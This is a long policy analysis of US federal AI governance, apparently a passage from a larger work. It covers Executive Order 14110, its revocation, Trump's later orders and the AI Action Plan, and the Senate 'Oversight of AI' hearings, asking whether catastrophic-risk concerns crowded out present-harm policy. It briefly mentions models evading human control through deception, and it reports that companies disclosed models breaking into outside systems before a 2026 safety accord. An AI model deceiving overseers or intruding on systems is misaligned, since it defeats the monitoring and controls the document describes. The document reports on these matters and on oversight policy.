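Congress had passed no general AI law when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction risk. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government, and it can use powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones. A president who wants to stop landlords' software from discriminating therefore has to work through the agencies that enforce housing law. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the federal standards institute.

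*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) begins with eight principles and a long list of definitions. Section 4 covers safety and security, and section 5 innovation and competition. The next four sections deal mostly with present harms to workers (6), civil rights (7), consumers, patients, passengers and students (8), and privacy (9). Section 10 covers the government's own use of AI, and section 11 covers work with other countries.

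### Safety and security

Section 4 contains nearly all the material on catastrophic risk. Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", which means a large general-purpose model that excels, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception.

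The order relied on the Defense Production Act for these models. This 1950 law lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. The Commerce Department had to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop such a model. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected both from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

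The order set provisional thresholds for these duties. The general threshold for models was the 10^26 operations of training computation already mentioned. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, a speed that would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes.

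These duties were binding but limited. A company had to report its test results, but it did not have to pass the tests, fix any problems found or withhold the model. Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the duties mainly applied to models that companies were still planning.

In January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had met every 90-day deadline, including the one for using the Defense Production Act, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). Researchers at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) could not confirm all of this. Their *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department revealed no details of its dealings with companies, not even which ones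 had to report.

Most of the rest of section 4 directed agencies to study or prepare something. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on the same danger. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The framework was voluntary, but agencies that fund biology research would require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The Commerce Department had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It published the proposed rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when Trump revoked the order.

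Section 4 also dealt with one present harm. It required the Commerce Department to report on ways to label AI-made content and ways to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The order called for guidance after the report, but it did not ban making such images or selling tools to make them.

### Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy

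The sections on present harms address many subjects and assign nearly every duty to an agency. The Labor Department had to publish best practices for employers and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring that uses AI. The housing department had to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software and to algorithms that decide who sees a housing advertisement. The Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The health department had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use to run benefit programs, covering unjust denials and appeals to a human. The budget office had to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.

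The order uses weaker wording for independent regulators, which presidents traditionally do not command, and only "encouraged" them to consider using their powers. These regulators include the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices fraud and unfair business practices, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees lenders. Some, such as the FTC, acted anyway. In March 2024 it issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, including with AI, and Stanford HAI counts the rule as progress under the order. Unlike most of what the order produced on present harms, the rule bound private parties.

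*On the Executive Order*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on a reading of the full text, found that the order ["mostly demands a lot of reports"], nearly all from within the government.

 The description in *On the Executive Order* fits section 4 almost as well, apart from the duties on model developers and cluster owners.

### Counting the directives

Stanford HAI's researchers split the order into 150 requirements and followed each one in a public tracker. The table's figures for sections 4 to 7 come from the tracker's rows. The figures for later sections are estimates based on the order's numbered paragraphs and on the finding in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) that sections 4, 5 and 10 contain about two-thirds of the requirements.

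| Section | Subject | Directives | New duties for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | 30 | Reports from developers of the largest models and owners of large clusters |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | 36 | None |
| 6 | Workers | 6 | None |
| 7 | Civil rights | 14 | None |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers, students | About 12 | None |
| 9 | Privacy | About 8 | None |
| 10 | Government use and hiring | About 35 | Indirect, through AI that agencies buy |
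| 11 | Work with other countries | About 8 | None |

Sections 6 to 9 contain about 40 directives. Stanford HAI counts 23 directives on the subjects closest to catastrophic risk: safety testing, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and weapons. It counts nearly as many, 21, on hiring AI specialists into the government. Stanford HAI warns that each directive counts once, whether it calls for a meeting or a major set of rules.

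In section 4, on safety, 90% of the directives had deadlines, compared with 64% for civil rights and 50% each for workers and privacy. This matters because Stanford HAI's earlier research found that agencies verifiably carry out tasks with deadlines much more often than those without. Some of the gap comes from the type of work, since enforcing civil rights law is a continuing job, while a report on bioweapons can be finished by a set date.

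Agencies did not neglect the civil rights tasks that had deadlines. Five directives in section 7 were due by late April 2024, and by that June Stanford HAI had confirmed four of them as complete. Of the twelve due by the same date in section 4, on safety and security, it had confirmed seven and listed five as in progress. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and security work is harder to verify from outside. Across the whole order, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* confirmed 49 of the 69 tasks due within 180 days that the White House had declared complete.

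### Why the binding duties were unequal

Only the safety section placed new duties directly on companies. The laws available to the president explain much of this, though a critic could reasonably see it as a sign of the White House's priorities. Federal law already prohibited discrimination by employers, landlords and lenders, whether or not they used software, and the order asked agencies to explain and enforce those laws. No equivalent law covered companies training dangerous models, so the White House used the Defense Production Act to get at least some information from them.

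That explanation has limits, because presidents have long used federal contracts to set conditions for private employers, and Biden could have tried to make contractors audit their hiring software for bias. The order called only for guidance on the subject. Its text doesn't show whether officials considered a stronger rule or why they might have rejected one.

### From the Blueprint to the budget office's rules

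The White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT was released, so it is a good record of what the administration wanted before the alarm about extinction from AI. It set out five principles for automated systems in government and business. *Primer*, published by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, notes that the Blueprint was nonbinding and that some advocates criticized it for this.

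The order cites the Blueprint as something to build on. More importantly, it directed the Office of Management and Budget to set minimum practices, based partly on the Blueprint, for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. The table compares the Blueprint's principles with the practices the order lists.

| Blueprint principle | Practice listed in the order |
|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Public consultation, checks on data quality, continuous monitoring |
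| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | Assessing and reducing unequal effects and discrimination |
| Data privacy | None in this list; section 9 covers privacy separately |
| Notice and explanation | Notice that AI is in use |
| Human alternatives and fallback | Human consideration and remedies after an adverse decision |

Most of the Blueprint therefore became mandatory for agencies. The clearest omission from the list is the right to an explanation. Private companies could still ignore the Blueprint.

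The budget office issued its rules, Memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. The memorandum treats AI as rights-impacting if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to essential services. For example, the software might help decide who gets a disability benefit. AI is safety-impacting if it could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, as software that controls a dam could. This second category concerns the government's own equipment and services, so it has little to do with the frontier models in section 4.

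Agencies had to assess the impact of both kinds of system, test them in realistic conditions, have them independently evaluated, monitor them and train the staff who used them. For rights-impacting systems, agencies also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, consult affected groups, tell people about adverse decisions and give them a way to appeal to a human. The memorandum encouraged agencies to explain those decisions but did not require it. An agency that could not comply by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver.

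These rules protected rights more than the Blueprint had, and more than the same memorandum protected physical safety. The waivers were a weakness, and the rules did not cover national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum. The rules did reach somewhat beyond federal offices. In its plan for state benefit programs, for instance, the health department explained how the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI applied to those programs.

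### Grunewald's review

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald published one of the first attempts to check the crowding-out claim against evidence, complaining that both sides had been asserting their answers without checking. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people concerned about existential risk. His first piece of evidence was the executive order, which addressed bias, fraud, deception, privacy and lost jobs. He argued that one might have expected the order to ignore these present harms if warnings about extinction distracted policymakers.

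Grunewald also looked at how critics received the order. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that same month about the loss of legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive, which is great to see". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, judged it good news on balance for openness in AI. *Scientific American* mentioned limitations but reported that every expert it contacted considered the order a meaningful step. Some people focused on present harms complained that the order would be hard to enforce, or that it paid too much attention to applications of AI and too little to data and development, but Grunewald found none who said it neglected present harms.

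This reception is fairly strong evidence that the order did not sideline these critics' concerns, because they had every reason to say so if it had. But they were reacting in the first days, when they could judge only the order's instructions, not their results. The complaint about enforcement anticipated the main weakness of sections 6 to 9.

Grunewald's second strand was Google search data from January 2022 onward. He estimated how searches for a topic changed when searches about existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. In simplified form, the model is:

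topic interest = a + b × (existential-risk interest) + c × (general AI interest) + everything else

Crowding out would make b negative. The table gives some of his estimates in standard deviations, which measure how much each series normally varies.

| Search topic | Estimate of b | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic bias | 0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
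| Algorithmic Justice League | 0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Emily Bender | 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |

For most topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The main exception with a negative effect is copyright, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The estimates are causal only if nothing in "everything else" also drives interest in existential risk. Grunewald admitted that this is unlikely and called the evidence weak. For example, a televised Senate hearing could lead people to search for both extinction and algorithmic bias, which would push b upward and could hide real crowding out. As a check, he tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for five well-known AI safety researchers, as it should. The estimates were positive for four of them but slightly negative for Paul Christiano.

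The third strand of evidence was that prominent critics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it, with sudden jumps for Meredith Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender. But following one camp doesn't stop a person from following the other, so this is weak evidence about competition for a scarce resource.

Money is scarcer, so the fourth strand, funding, is more useful. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Grunewald noted that foundations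 can take many months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible yet.

Last, he compared AI with environmental policy, where worry about distant climate catastrophe might have displaced work on air pollution. He found no clear sign that it had, since rich countries had largely dealt with air pollution first and poor countries had not neglected it. But he concluded that each such case depends on its details. As evidence on the other side, he noted that three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park concerned subjects related to existential risk.

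Grunewald called each strand of evidence weak on its own. He claimed only that together they gave "some reason" to think attention to existential risk had not yet reduced attention or resources for present harms, which is a fair reading of the evidence he had.

### What the order can test

The order added to existing present-harm policy. Most of the earlier commitments survived, and they became stronger inside the government. This is evidence against the view that talk of extinction would push discrimination and fraud off the agenda. It does not rule out a milder effect. Without such talk, the order might have contained fifty directives on present harms instead of about forty, or might have bound some companies on discrimination.

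The order is also fairly weak evidence against crowding out, because more than fifty federal bodies shared the work. The housing department's lawyers, for example, would not have worked on bioweapons anyway. Limited resources would force trade-offs first in offices that had to do both kinds of work, such as NIST. On 29 April 2024, NIST released drafts on the risks of generative AI, on secure software for dual-use models and on AI-made content, including sexual images. At least at the drafting stage, it did not delay its work on AI-made content to finish the other drafts.

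The budget office's guidance on agencies' use of AI is a more revealing case. A 2020 law, the AI in Government Act, required it by the autumn of 2021, but the office did not issue it until 2024, as M-24-10, after the order set a new deadline. The surge of interest in AI probably helped present-harm policy here, although ChatGPT's popularity may have helped more than fear of extinction did.

The timing is also consistent with some crowding out. In early May 2023, before the extinction statement, the White House promised a draft of this guidance by the summer. The budget office released it on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. Work on the order's safety section may have delayed the draft, or officials may have wanted to publish it with the order. Either way, the delay lasted a few months and followed a wait of about two years that began well before the public alarm about extinction.

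## Trump's AI orders and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the notes in CounselStack's online copy of the US Code, he did so through Executive Order 14148. That order revoked a list of 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with one on racial equity first and the AI order fifty-ninth. Its opening section criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate rules, and did not mention AI. The Republican platform of July 2024 had promised the repeal, claiming that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology.

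The revocation ended both the present-harm sections, on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and the main binding rule on catastrophic risk, which required developers to report on their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 to turn that requirement into a regulation with quarterly reports, but never finalized it. The guidance, test methods and budget office rules that agencies had already issued stayed in place until withdrawn.

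### Executive Order 14179

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order, barely more than a page long, sets a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not mention bioweapons, loss of control, discrimination or fraud.

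The order required Trump's advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The review applied equally to work on catastrophic risks, such as a test for bioweapons knowledge, and work on present harms, such as guidance on hiring software. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan and the budget office 60 days to revise its rules on how agencies use and buy AI.

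Some agencies acted before the review was done. In late January the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April, Trump told agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Many complaints about software are of this kind. For example, a hiring filter that prefers applicants who live near the office may reject more Black applicants without being designed to. The April order covered jobs, housing and lending whether or not a computer was involved, and catastrophic risk played no part in it.

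The new administration was no friendlier to catastrophic-risk policy. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

### The budget office's replacement rules

The budget office issued its new memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21, on the use of AI, replaced M-24-10, and M-25-22 replaced the rules on buying it. M-25-21's definition of risk still includes "efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

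M-25-21 kept more of Biden's framework than the rhetoric suggests. It merged the old categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact" AI, with similar criteria. Agencies still have to test these systems before use, assess their impact (including on civil rights and privacy), monitor them, train staff and offer people a human review.

Agencies no longer had a separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination. They no longer had to notify people of adverse decisions or, where practicable, let them have a human decide instead. Without notice, people may never learn that software contributed to a refusal, which makes an appeal less useful to them. The agencies' deadline also moved back 16 months, to April 2026.

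The budget office weakened present-harm policy, but no catastrophic-risk provision replaced what it cut. The stated aim was to get agencies to adopt AI faster.

### The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He gave the center a largely national-security agenda of testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and assessing foreign models. He also assigned it to represent American interests against foreign regulation.

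An earlier change shows more clearly what officials wanted to remove. In March 2025 *Wired* reported on a new agreement for the institute's outside research partners. It no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, dropped work on labeling AI-made content, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias."

In 2025 the AI Safety Institute dropped its fairness work but kept its weapons work. This looks like the year's closest case of catastrophic-risk policy replacing present-harm policy. But under Biden, the institute's published tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models had already concentrated on biology, cyberattack and software development, and its work on present harms was mostly about AI-made content, including sexual images. The renaming narrowed the institute's stated mission more than it narrowed its testing.

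### The AI Action Plan, item by item

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The plan is a list of recommendations to agencies and does not by itself bind any company. Its 30 items fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Items | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | National-security tests of frontier models; biosecurity; research on interpretability, control and robustness | 3 |
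| Both kinds of risk | Evaluation methods; incident response; cybersecurity of critical infrastructure; secure design | 4 |
| Protection from present harms | Fake evidence in court; help for displaced workers | 2 |
| Looser rules on present harms | Removal of "red tape"; free speech and "American values" | 2 |
| Neither | Data centers, power, chips, exports, science, military and civilian use of AI, and others | 19 |

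Nearly two-thirds of the items have little to do with either kind of risk. The drafters seem to have focused mainly on building more AI and selling it abroad.

The catastrophic-risk items are serious, however. CAISI is to work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also keeps Biden's condition on buying synthetic DNA with federal research money but calls for enforcing it, whereas Biden's version relied on suppliers to attest that they complied. This work fell behind too, as the White House missed the 90-day deadline Trump had set in May 2025 for a revised screening framework.

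Testing capacity is limited even within biosecurity. In a guide to the plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns CAISI against spreading its effort over lower-consequence risks. It advises officials to decide first which outcomes matter most, then identify which model capabilities could lead to them, and then write tests. If CAISI followed this advice, it would have little time for bias, but also little for many biological risks.

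The plan's research item covers interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership*, the reasoning is that the workings of these systems are "poorly understood", so their behavior is hard to predict, which makes them hard to use in defense. The research could reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but the plan justifies it largely on grounds of military reliability.

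The plan recognizes malicious deepfakes as a harm and credits the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against sharing intimate images without consent. Its own recommendations concern the courts. NIST would develop a benchmark for detecting fake evidence, and the Justice Department would comment on proposed evidence rules. These measures would help defendants framed with fake recordings, but not people who lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

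The Action Plan's item on workers proposes retraining and better statistics on job losses. It does not cover surveillance or discrimination by management software, both of which Biden's order had asked the Labor Department to address.

In the plan's section on red tape, the White House asked for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and settlements to make sure they did not burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cited the plan when it canceled its settlement with Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. The government withdrew a binding protection against a present harm because it considered the protection too burdensome for business. But the commission had opened an inquiry in September into chatbots that act as companions to children, so it had not abandoned all work on present harms.

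The plan also says that federal money for AI should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws", according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan* by the privacy association IAPP.

### The risk framework and "woke AI"

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that helps organizations find and reduce risks from their AI systems. The plan directs NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from the framework, according to the news site Tech Policy Press.

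The instruction fits the framework poorly. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The framework does recommend diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. It also lists "harmful bias managed" among the features of trustworthy AI, which NIST could arguably keep. NIST's companion guide to generative AI, written under Biden's order, covers false information. It also covers weapons, so withdrawing the whole guide would have removed the text on both.

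Deleting words from a voluntary framework doesn't take away anyone's legal rights, but it can still matter because companies copy the framework into their own procedures and some state laws give legal credit to firms that follow it.

Trump signed an order on the same theme, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day the plan was released. It lets agencies buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI, and its examples include an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. A senior official called DEI the "main" target, according to FedScoop, a federal technology news site.

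Officials presented the order as protection against biased AI, and in a sense it is a present-harm rule, because a model that falsifies history harms people who rely on it. But "bias" had come to mean political slant in a model's answers rather than unequal treatment of people. The order addresses what a chatbot tells a civil servant and offers nothing to a rental applicant wrongly rejected by a landlord's software.

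### The December 2025 order against state laws

By late 2025 the states had passed most of the binding American rules on AI. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he objects to a patchwork of 50 regimes and argues that some state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models. He singles out only Colorado's law, which addresses "algorithmic discrimination", and argues that a developer might have to make a model give false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

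A president cannot override a state law by order, so this order pressures states instead. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order also told the communications regulator to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would override state laws with federal law.

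The proposed bill would exempt state laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI, and advisers could add other subjects. The exceptions do not include state laws on discrimination, privacy or catastrophic risk. The sections on lawsuits and broadband money contain no such list.

A draft of the order that leaked in November shows more clearly the administration's hostility to both catastrophic-risk and present-harm laws. It criticized California's new law on frontier models along with Colorado's AI law, and dismissed the catastrophic risk that motivated California's as speculation. The final order no longer named California, but its plan for a national disclosure standard would still threaten the state's law. The order offered no frontier rules in return for the loss of Colorado's protections, so it was not an exchange of one kind of law for the other.

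The White House sent its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. It asked for parental controls and other protections for children, action against AI-assisted scams aimed at older people, and limits on states' power to regulate how companies develop AI. Its main request on frontier models was that security agencies have enough expertise to understand them.

### Frontier models in 2026

Catastrophic risk returned to White House policy in spring 2026, mainly as fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The accounting firm EY reports that on 5 May CAISI announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test models before release. Trump was due to issue an executive order on 21 May at an event with company executives, but he canceled the event. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

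Trump signed a weaker version of the AI executive order on 2 June without a ceremony. The earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and the final order asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Industry had complained of overregulation.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending government and private computer systems. Its section on frontier models directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Unlike compute thresholds, these tests measure a capability directly, but outsiders cannot check where the director sets the line.

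Under the 2026 order, developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Biden's order required companies to share test results, but not the model itself. The 2026 order is narrower as catastrophic-risk policy because its tests cover only cyber capabilities.

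The order has no provisions on discrimination, privacy or children. The closest it comes to addressing present harms is instructing the Attorney General to prioritize prosecutions under laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. This instruction applies only when the offender breaks into a computer, such as by using an AI agent to steal a bank's customer records, so it doesn't cover a caller who clones a grandson's voice to ask for money. The cyber provisions have some present value because they also aim to get better defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which criminals already attack. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership.

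On 29 September, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
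- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the rest

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and that the text leaves room for later laws. It names only risks from frontier models and makes no commitment on fraud, sexual deepfakes or discrimination. An order issued the same day, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), only replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.

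### Why the harm provisions went

The table follows the main provisions from Biden's last months to 2026.

| Provision | What happened | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on the largest models | Ended in January 2025; voluntary access from 2026 | Burden on innovation |
| Tests of frontier models | Kept, with a security focus | National security |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Kept on paper; stricter version planned but late | Biosecurity |
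| Safeguards for agencies' own high-stakes AI | Mostly kept, later deadline | Faster adoption |
| Duty on agencies to find and reduce discrimination | Dropped as a separate duty | Ideology and faster adoption |
| Federal guidance on AI in hiring | Withdrawn | Ideology |
| State laws on discrimination by AI | Under legal and financial pressure | Ideology and burden |
| Protection of children and victims of sexual deepfakes | Supported | Harm to victims |

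Model testing survived while civil rights guidance disappeared, as the second and sixth rows show. Those two rows alone suggest that testing replaced the guidance, but three features of the record count against that interpretation.

The first is timing. Trump revoked the harm provisions and the one binding frontier rule on the same day. Three days later, he signed an order that called for revising the agency rules and contained no catastrophic-risk provisions. The security items came in June and July, so they could hardly have displaced the provisions cut in January.

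The cuts fell mainly on discrimination policy, while children and victims of sexual deepfakes kept the administration's support. If worry about bioweapons had used up officials' attention, the cuts should have fallen on present harms in general. The division is political, and the campaign against disparate-impact cases made the same one in areas unrelated to AI.

Deregulation then weakened catastrophic-risk policy as well. Trump said he shelved the May 2026 draft to stay ahead of China, and that same aim weakened a frontier order. A similar wish to relieve business ended the settlement on fake reviews. Federal policy also retreated from catastrophic risk between January and June 2025, a period that can be used to test the crowding-out claim. Protections against discrimination did not gain from that retreat, and federal rules of both kinds shrank.

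Most of the cuts are therefore unrelated removals. Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence on their own, but here they match what the officials did, and a party platform had announced the same reasons six months before the first cut.

One could still argue that treating AI as a security matter made the cuts easier. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift of emphasis from "safety" to "security". "Safety" had covered biased benefits systems as well as bioweapons, and "security" hardly covers the former. An administration that tests for bioweapons can present itself as responsible about AI while it drops fairness. It may also face less opposition, because groups that get part of what they want may fight less hard for the rest. According to MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the plan's items on biosecurity,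 synthetic media and model testing, several of which it had proposed.

This argument is plausible for the institute, where a security mission replaced a broader one. But the security mission probably does more to explain why the institute survived than why its fairness work ended. In February 2025, journalists reported that layoffs at NIST could gut the institute, and a narrower mission gave the administration a reason to keep it. Without that mission, the institute would more likely have closed, and its fairness work would have ended anyway. The employment commission had removed its hiring guidance months earlier, without replacing it with a security program.

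The crowding-out argument is harder to dismiss for 2026. By then the White House was devoting an executive order, a summit of chief executives and senior staff time to frontier models, and neither the June order nor the September accord added or removed protections against discrimination or ordinary fraud. Leaving out discrimination protections counts as crowding out only if this White House would otherwise have used the time to regulate hiring software, and it had attacked Colorado for doing so the previous December. Crowding out is more plausible for fraud, because the March recommendations had asked Congress to act on scams against older people, and the June order left out most of those scams even though it dealt with AI crime.

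## Congressional hearings and forums, 2023 to 2026

Only Congress could impose a lasting new federal duty on employers or AI developers. From spring 2023, its committees held a long series of hearings on what such a law might contain. Hearings don't change the law, but they are a good place to look for crowding out because a senator with seven minutes to question a witness has to choose what to ask about.

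### The "Oversight of AI" series

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the six best-known hearings. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

| Date | Topic | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Rules for AI | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
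| 25 July 2023 | Principles for regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| 12 September 2023 | Legislation | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| 10 January 2024 | Journalism | Danielle Coffey (News Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) |
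| 16 April 2024 | Election deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire's secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| 17 September 2024 | Insiders' perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown, formerly on OpenAI's board), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face, formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

None of the six had catastrophic risk as its announced topic. Two each dealt with a single present harm, one with news publishers' loss of income and the other with faked recordings in elections. The September 2023 hearing covered many topics. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, lists accountability, the labeling of content, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property. Catastrophic risk came up most in July 2023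 and in the last hearing, where Saunders warned that companies might build human-level AI within a few years without being able to control it.

### May 2023

The first hearing took place almost eight weeks after the letter calling for a pause and two weeks before the statement on extinction risk. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by a software clone of his voice. He then listed harms that people had already "seen": disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. He said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs.

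He returned to jobs in his first questions to Altman, recasting a warning about extinction as a question about employment. He quoted Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered at length about jobs. Marcus then pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Pressed again, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways.

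Catastrophic risk otherwise came up mainly when senators asked how to regulate. Altman wanted a federal agency to license models above some level of capability. When Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what the license would be for, he said it was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, rather than for what current models could do. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which capabilities should trigger the rule, and Altman named manipulating people's beliefs and helping to create new biological agents. Montgomery argued instead for a law that would regulate uses such as hiring and credit rather than the underlying models.

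These proposals compete in one respect, because a license for the largest models would do little for someone rejected by a simple hiring filter. But nobody at the hearing asked Congress to choose between them. Of the witnesses, Montgomery came closest to the crowding-out claim when she worried that setting up an agency might "slow down regulation to address real risks right now". When Cory Booker of New Jersey questioned her, she accepted that Congress could strengthen existing regulators while also planning a new one.

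### Sorting the May questions

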